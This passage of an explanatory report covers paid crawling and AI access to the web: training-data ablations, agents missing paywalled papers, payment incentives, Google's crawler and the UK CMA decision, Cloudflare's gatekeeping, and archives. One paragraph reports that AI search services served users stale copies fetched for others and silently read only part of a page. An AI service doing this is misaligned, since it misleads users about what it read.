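Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect on models directly. They trained one model on an educational selection from FineWeb and another on the same text minus the 8% from sites that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025. For a third model, they also removed everything from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4%. The models were otherwise identical, each with 1.5 billion parameters.

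On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average scores were 42.5 with all the text, 42.8 without the restricted sites and 42.6 without the news publishers. These differences are small enough to be chance. But removing the restricted sites made the model worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and easier to mislead with altered facts.

Medicine was the clearest exception. The researchers gave a model trained only on permitted text a last round of training, with or without the restricted medical sites. After 1.7 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training in total, adding those sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. After only 100 billion tokens, adding them brought little or no gain.

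Losing the news publishers mattered so little partly because other sites republish their articles. After the researchers removed the restricted sites, documents that shared a long identical passage with The New York Times were still three-quarters as common as before. Other sources also report the same facts, and even on questions about particular Times articles, the score fell only from 28.9 to 27.5. This is reassuring for AI companies but discouraging for publishers who want to sell their archives for training.

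The results may not carry over to much larger models, which can retain more of their training data. Restrictions have also had little time to affect models. More than 20% of the educational text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from sites that now disallow its crawler, but developers can still train on the old copies. A model could miss whatever those sites have published since.

### What answers lose

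An answer built from fetched pages is more sensitive to a gate, because the agent may need a figure that only one page contains.

The nearest thing to a direct test of paid access comes from weather research. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked agents to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. An earlier review by hand had found 102 of them. Two coding agents searched once without any subscription and once through a researcher's university library login:

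| Agent | Found without the login | Found with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

The login also changed which articles they found. Without it, Codex found 28% of those published before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onwards. With it, Codex found 72% and 74%. An agent without subscriptions may therefore give an answer that looks complete but relies heavily on recent work.

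Agents can also be shut out of free pages if a site blocks bots by default. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles without the login because the website refused its automated requests. Codex got in and found eight.

Access also didn't guarantee good use of the articles. When the researchers gave three AI tools all 102 articles as files, the tools correctly picked out the 18 that discuss the weather pattern in depth. But they also wrongly included 40% to 79% of the other 84, which only mention it in passing. Two experts judged the tools' written reviews largely accurate but found little insight in them.

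The test covered one narrow topic, with one search per agent under each condition, and the login gave access to subscriptions instead of single paid pages. Other research suggests that the problem is common in science. According to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), a research agent limited to open-access papers may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. Its developers restricted it because automated access to licensed journals costs too much. Agents that do research themselves would be unable to build on results they can't reach or check whether their own findings are new, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

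Paywalls explain only part of what agents miss. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven agents looked for older papers on how a heart protein binds calcium. Even the best agent missed about half of the papers experts had chosen. Of the real papers the agents cited, 37% were closed or paywalled, so a paywall doesn't always stop an agent from finding a paper, though it may stop the agent from reading more than the abstract.

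Nobody appears to have published a test that gives one agent the same questions with and without money for paid pages, then has people grade the answers without knowing which were which. Such a test would settle whether access to paid pages makes answers to ordinary questions better or worse. The small models in *When Knowledge Is Not Free* did buy evidence, but only in a simulation.

Such a test would also have to check what the agent did with each page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested commercial AI search services with web pages that each carried a unique code, to trace every answer to a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered one user's question from a copy fetched for another user, and largely ignored the page's instructions about how long to keep a copy. xAI read only the first half-megabyte of a page, without telling the user. An AI company could therefore pay for a current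 page and still give someone an old or incomplete version of it.

### What does payment reward?

Payment improves what models read only if it goes to people who find things out. Suppose an investigation costs a newspaper $5,000. At a cent a fetch, the newspaper needs half a million paid fetches to break even. A website that has software rewrite the story for 10 cents needs ten. If AI companies treat the two pages as equally good, per-page fees will mostly fund rewriting.

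Peyronnet similarly argues that paid crawling favors good pages over bad ones only if the AI company can estimate what a page is worth and refuses to pay more. Paying for new work instead of the archive gives publishers a reason to keep reporting, but also a reason to split one story into several.

Copies also cause problems under the seemingly fairer method of paying each source for its contribution to an answer. The usual formula, the Shapley value, pays each source the average of what it adds to the answer across every order in which the sources could be added. If a newspaper's report and a copy of it each contain everything the answer needs, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. With nine copies, the newspaper would get a tenth. To avoid splitting the newspaper's payment with copies, the payment system would first have to identify the original.

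*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models creators with strong property rights who sell their work as training data to one powerful AI company. Even without copies, the company pays too little to bring out the best work, because a dominant buyer can usually hold prices down. It also prefers representative material, so the shortfall is greatest for the most original creators, which the researchers call the "originality penalty". They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to their contribution. This restores efficiency in the model, but it assumes that the intermediary knows what everyone contributed.

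The penalty applies to training. The incentive may be the reverse for answers, since content on subjects with little competing coverage tended to earn more in Google's pilot. A newspaper's exclusive reporting is probably worth more to answer engines than to companies training models.

Payment can also keep a creator producing work mainly to train AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells two creators' work alongside an AI system trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to preserve the weaker creator's sales, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it must pay, it can let those sales disappear, because the payments keep her supplying data.

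In this model, both creators earn more when the platform pays for data, but consumers are worse off. The AI is equally good either way. The result also depends on how the platform divides the money. An equal split can support a creator whose work adds very little, while a split based on contribution may not. The creators can't change the quality of their work, so the model doesn't test whether payment would raise or lower that quality.

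There is no good evidence yet of how payment changes what publishers produce, because few of them are paid much. Zhao and Berman's data show how publishers responded to the earlier threat from chatbots. From November 2022, news sites added interactive features such as buttons and forms about 68% faster than large retail sites did, and advertising technology about 50% faster, but they didn't publish more text. Job advertisements for writers and editors held up better than those for other roles, so there was no sign at that stage of the collapse in production that Peyronnet's model allows for.

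Zhao and Berman see the richer pages as a way to offer readers something a chatbot can't easily copy. That may keep people visiting, but it can also prevent a paying company from getting the information. None of the services in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* read content that appears only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, which is how many interactive charts and maps work. If a newspaper publishes its harbour data only as an interactive map of this kind, an agent could pay for the page and still not see the figures.

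## Who can still read the web when reading costs money?

At the prices websites now ask, a person's agent can read for almost nothing, but anyone who wants a large part of the web faces a real bill:

| Pages read | At $0.001 a page | At $0.01 a page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 billion | $1 million | $10 million |

A large AI company could easily afford even the largest of these sums. OpenAI's contract with News Corp is worth an average of more than $50 million a year, over five times the $10 million that a billion pages would cost at a cent each.

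A start-up that runs a search service has to keep its copies of web pages current. If it fetches a million pages daily, it makes 365 million fetches a year, which cost $365,000 at $0.001 each or $3.65 million at $0.01 each. The lower sum would pay a few engineers for a year, and the higher one may be more than the company has raised.

Fan and colleagues' longest training run, which suggests the scale a university group might work at, used 1.7 trillion tokens. At about 1,000 tokens a page, that is up to 1.7 billion pages. If every site charged, they would cost $1.7 million at $0.001 a page or $17 million at $0.01. Most sites don't charge, and if only the 8% of pages from sites that disallow AI crawlers had a price, the bill would be $136,000 or $1.36 million. A good research grant might cover the $136,000.

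Someone who runs an open model at home, with an agent that reads 50 paid pages a day, would pay about $18 a year at $0.001 per page, or $183 at $0.01. That is affordable, but this person has no one to share the price of each page with, while an AI company with the right licence can buy a page once and use it for thousands of customers.

Established companies also have copies of pages they collected when crawling was free, and a newcomer has to buy the equivalent or do without. But a posted price may suit a newcomer better than the private contracts it replaces. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that start-ups could buy data they would never have been able to negotiate for, while larger companies lose the ability to scrape freely. At a cent a page, a start-up could buy 10,000 pages for $100 without needing a lawyer to negotiate a contract. Charging therefore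 hurts small buyers most if they could otherwise crawl for free, and may help them if they would otherwise be refused access.

### Google's combined crawler

Google avoids most of these charges because its main crawler, Googlebot, serves both search and AI features. A site that blocks or charges Googlebot risks losing the visitors it gets from Google Search.

Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies, but they don't explain how Cloudflare calculated this. Cloudflare would also benefit commercially if Google used a separate crawler for AI, because its customers could then block or charge that crawler without giving up search traffic. It is still plausible that Google has more access, since many sites block AI crawlers but few can do without the search traffic that Googlebot brings.

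Google does offer site owners three ways to limit what it does with a page, which Google's *Search generative AI control* help page sets out:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended, a name that owners can disallow in robots.txt | Training, including for the models that write AI answers in Search | The page can still appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
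| Search generative AI control, a setting in Search Console | Links and content in Search's AI features | Training, and ordinary search results |
| `noindex`, an instruction on the page | Any appearance in Google Search | Nothing in Search, so the page loses all its search visitors |

None of these controls blocks Googlebot. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* points out that Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Googlebot also has to fetch a page to find a `noindex` instruction. The controls offer no way to set a price, so an owner can use them to withhold a page from an AI feature but not to sell it.

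### Why Britain didn't split the crawler

Google introduced the Search Console setting in June 2026, under pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA had considered making Google use separate crawlers. Its final decision of June 3, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), explains why it chose better controls instead.

Google called separation an extreme remedy that would disrupt search, and described Search as one integrated product. It also objected to separate controls for training and for answers in its AI products outside Search. It argued that these would let publishers free-ride by accepting the visitors that answers bring while withholding the text needed to train the models.

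Some publishers replied that a second crawler would add little load to their servers and would make Google easier to monitor. A trade association noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers.

The CMA replied that a small cost to each site adds up to a large one across Google's whole index. It also rejected the comparison with Google's existing specialised crawlers. Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3%, so a second crawler covering the whole web would be a much larger project. Better controls would achieve the same aim at a lower cost.

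That is a reasonable conclusion if the aim is to let publishers refuse. A separate crawler would also let them charge and see in their own logs what Google had fetched for AI. With a control, they depend on Google to apply it and on the CMA to check that Google does.

Google has to provide controls for single pages and directories as well as whole sites, though it said the page-level controls would take nine months to build. Site owners can also refuse to have their content used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular job, but Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned. Google can't demote a site in ordinary search results for opting out.

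Publishers can now estimate how many visits they would lose by opting out. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added clicks from AI features to Search Console on December 1.

Opting out doesn't stop Google from showing an AI answer. Suppose a newspaper gets 900 visits a week from ordinary Google links and 100 from links inside AI answers. If it opts out, it loses the 100, and its visits from ordinary links may not recover at all, because Google can still write the answer from other newspapers and show it above those links. Opting out works much better if most of the sites covering a subject do it together, or if the newspaper has something nobody else has.

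Some respondents told the CMA that publishers might feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. The newspaper publisher DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA expects the opt-out controls to strengthen publishers' position, but it told Parliament that it will monitor what publishers are paid and may address payment for content if the exchange still isn't fair.

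### The European investigation

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and hasn't reached a decision. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with answers due on August 28, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google has since begun offering the opt-out worldwide.

Five French associations of publishers and digital businesses added a complaint in October. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they object to Google using their content, without transparency or effective control, for features likely to replace visits to their sites. The associations haven't published the complaint or any traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence. The Commission could impose binding changes or a fine of up to 10%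 of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

A separate EU decision this year fined Google €460 million over nine of its search services. That finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), so the decision doesn't settle whether publishers can refuse or charge.

### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper too?

More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network, including 36% of the most-visited sites. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also Cloudflare customers. Cloudflare chooses the default settings, decides which bots count as verified and handles the payments. The Internet Governance Project warns that it could become a "bottleneck or gatekeeper", and compares the risk to the antitrust concerns about Google's advertising network.

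Cloudflare's power to decide which bots are verified is probably the most important one for a newcomer. Some sites' protection settings block bots that Cloudflare hasn't verified, so a start-up that fails to get verified can lose access to sites whose owners have never heard of it.

Defaults matter because many owners never change them. In *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, Manic (2026) criticises Cloudflare for writing sites' robots.txt files from three settings that can't express a policy for each crawler. An owner who would admit a small research crawler but not a large AI company's has to write that rule separately. Defaults can also favour companies that are already powerful, as Cloudflare's current exception for the combined crawlers of Apple, Google and Microsoft does.

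Stratechery's introduction to *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince* says that Prince considers this a legitimate use of Cloudflare's power, and that Google may still have the final say over the future of the web.

Cloudflare's power is also limited. Web Bot Auth and x402 are open designs that anyone can adopt. A publisher can use TollBit or Amazon's gateway instead, or eventually run something like Chowdhury's terms.txt on its own server. If Cloudflare took too large a share of the payments, its customers could leave.

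That competition protects publishers more than it protects crawlers. A publisher can choose among gateways, but a crawler that wants a particular newspaper has to use whichever gateway the newspaper chose. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The newspaper would notice if Cloudflare turned away OpenAI, and might complain or switch, but it probably wouldn't notice the loss of a start-up that would have paid it $30 a year.

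Regulation wouldn't necessarily improve matters. The Internet Governance Project cites research finding that neutrality rules for internet providers sometimes help and sometimes reduce the total benefit to everyone involved. A narrower safeguard would be for Cloudflare to publish its reasons for refusing to verify a bot and let the bot's operator appeal to someone outside the company.

### Archives and researchers

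Common Crawl, a non-profit that supplies much of the open text used to train models, releases a collection of roughly two billion pages about once a month. If every site charged it Cloudflare's minimum price of a tenth of a cent a page, each release would cost about $2 million. At a cent a page, it would cost about $20 million. The Internet Archive announced in October 2025 that it had saved a trillion web pages, which would have cost $1 billion at Cloudflare's minimum price.

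Neither organisation could pay such sums, so both depend on sites letting them in for free. But they also pass on what they collect, which makes them awkward for a publisher trying to sell the same pages. In August 2025, Reddit told The Verge that AI companies had been copying its posts from the Internet Archive, and it restricted the Archive's crawler to little more than Reddit's home page.

The British decision may add to this pressure. Publishers asked the CMA to stop Google from using opted-out pages found in open datasets. The CMA declined because anyone can use those datasets. A publisher that wants a complete opt-out therefore has a reason to refuse Common Crawl too. If it does, researchers who use Common Crawl would also lose those pages.

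Some exemptions already exist:

- **By choice of the owner:** Pay Per Crawl lets a site charge AI companies and set an archive's crawler to Allow. RSL licences can offer different terms to educational users. An archive still needs thousands of owners to make that choice.
- **Legal deposit:** Britain's deposit libraries, such as the British Library, can copy British websites without permission. They can also require publishers to supply login details for pages behind a paywall. In return, readers can generally see the copies only on library premises.
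- **European research law:** The text-mining exception for research organisations removes the need for a copyright licence, but doesn't entitle them to free access.

Legal deposit is the strongest of the three because it covers access as well as copying, but it serves readers in a library and wouldn't let a university train a model. Creative Commons has proposed that any pay-to-crawl system preserve public-interest access and that sites be able to slow crawlers as well as block them. Slowing a crawler limits the cost of serving it, which is the main harm an archive causes to a site that isn't selling its pages.

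### Agents that read on a person's behalf

A payment gateway is unlikely to affect ordinary accessibility software. A screen reader reads aloud a page that the user's browser has already fetched, so the site treats the request as a human visit. A blind person may also use an AI assistant that fetches pages through a company's server, describes charts and fills in forms. Its requests look like those of any other agent, so the site may charge for them or block them.

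Bandara and colleagues propose a broader rule that would cover this case. An agent acting for a person would have the same right to read as that person, and the same duty to pay. If someone subscribes to a newspaper, their agent could read it too. If a page is free for people, an agent could also read it for free, up to a rate limit, and heavier use would require a subscription measured in tokens.

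The free allowance is fair to the blind user and to the person with an open model at home. It is less fair to a site that depends on advertising, because the agent doesn't look at the ads. It would also be hard to limit to personal use. If an AI company runs agents for a million people and each can read 20 free pages a day, the company can fetch 20 million pages a day and keep copies. A site would need some assurance that each page went only to the person who asked for it.

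Exemptions based on purpose have a similar weakness, because Web Bot Auth can prove which university sent a request but not why. A list of approved institutions is easier to check, though it would leave out an independent researcher or a doctoral student with a new crawler. A small free allowance for everyone, plus exemptions for known archives and libraries, would probably exclude fewer people than either rule alone.

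### Do small publishers gain?

So far, nearly all the known money has gone to large publishers. Weiss and colleagues cite these publishers' licensing agreements as evidence that content has value, but acknowledge that most licences are still custom-made and unlikely to replace the income publishers have lost. No comparable figures show small publishers earning much from charging crawlers. The developer in Kyoto earned about 5 cents in 30 days, and some smaller sites in Google's pilot earned less than $1,000 over several months.

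Gateways remove one disadvantage of being small. A site with no lawyers or sales staff can set a price in minutes, and Cloudflare collects the money. But the site's income is proportional to its paid fetches. At a cent each, a site with 10,000 fetches a month would earn $1,200 a year before fees, and only if every crawler pays.

Small sites' bigger disadvantage is weak bargaining power, since an AI company can often replace one local news site with another. The exceptions are sites with material that people want and can't find elsewhere.

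Collective licensing could help small publishers, because an AI company would find it much harder to replace 5,000 local sites than to replace one. If the group divides the money by number of fetches, though, its largest members will get most of it. In Canada, Google pays a collective C$100 million a year for news links, and the collective divides most of the money among news outlets by how much journalistic work they do. Small newsrooms get a share without negotiating, but Google agreed to pay only after Canada passed a law that could have forced it to bargain.
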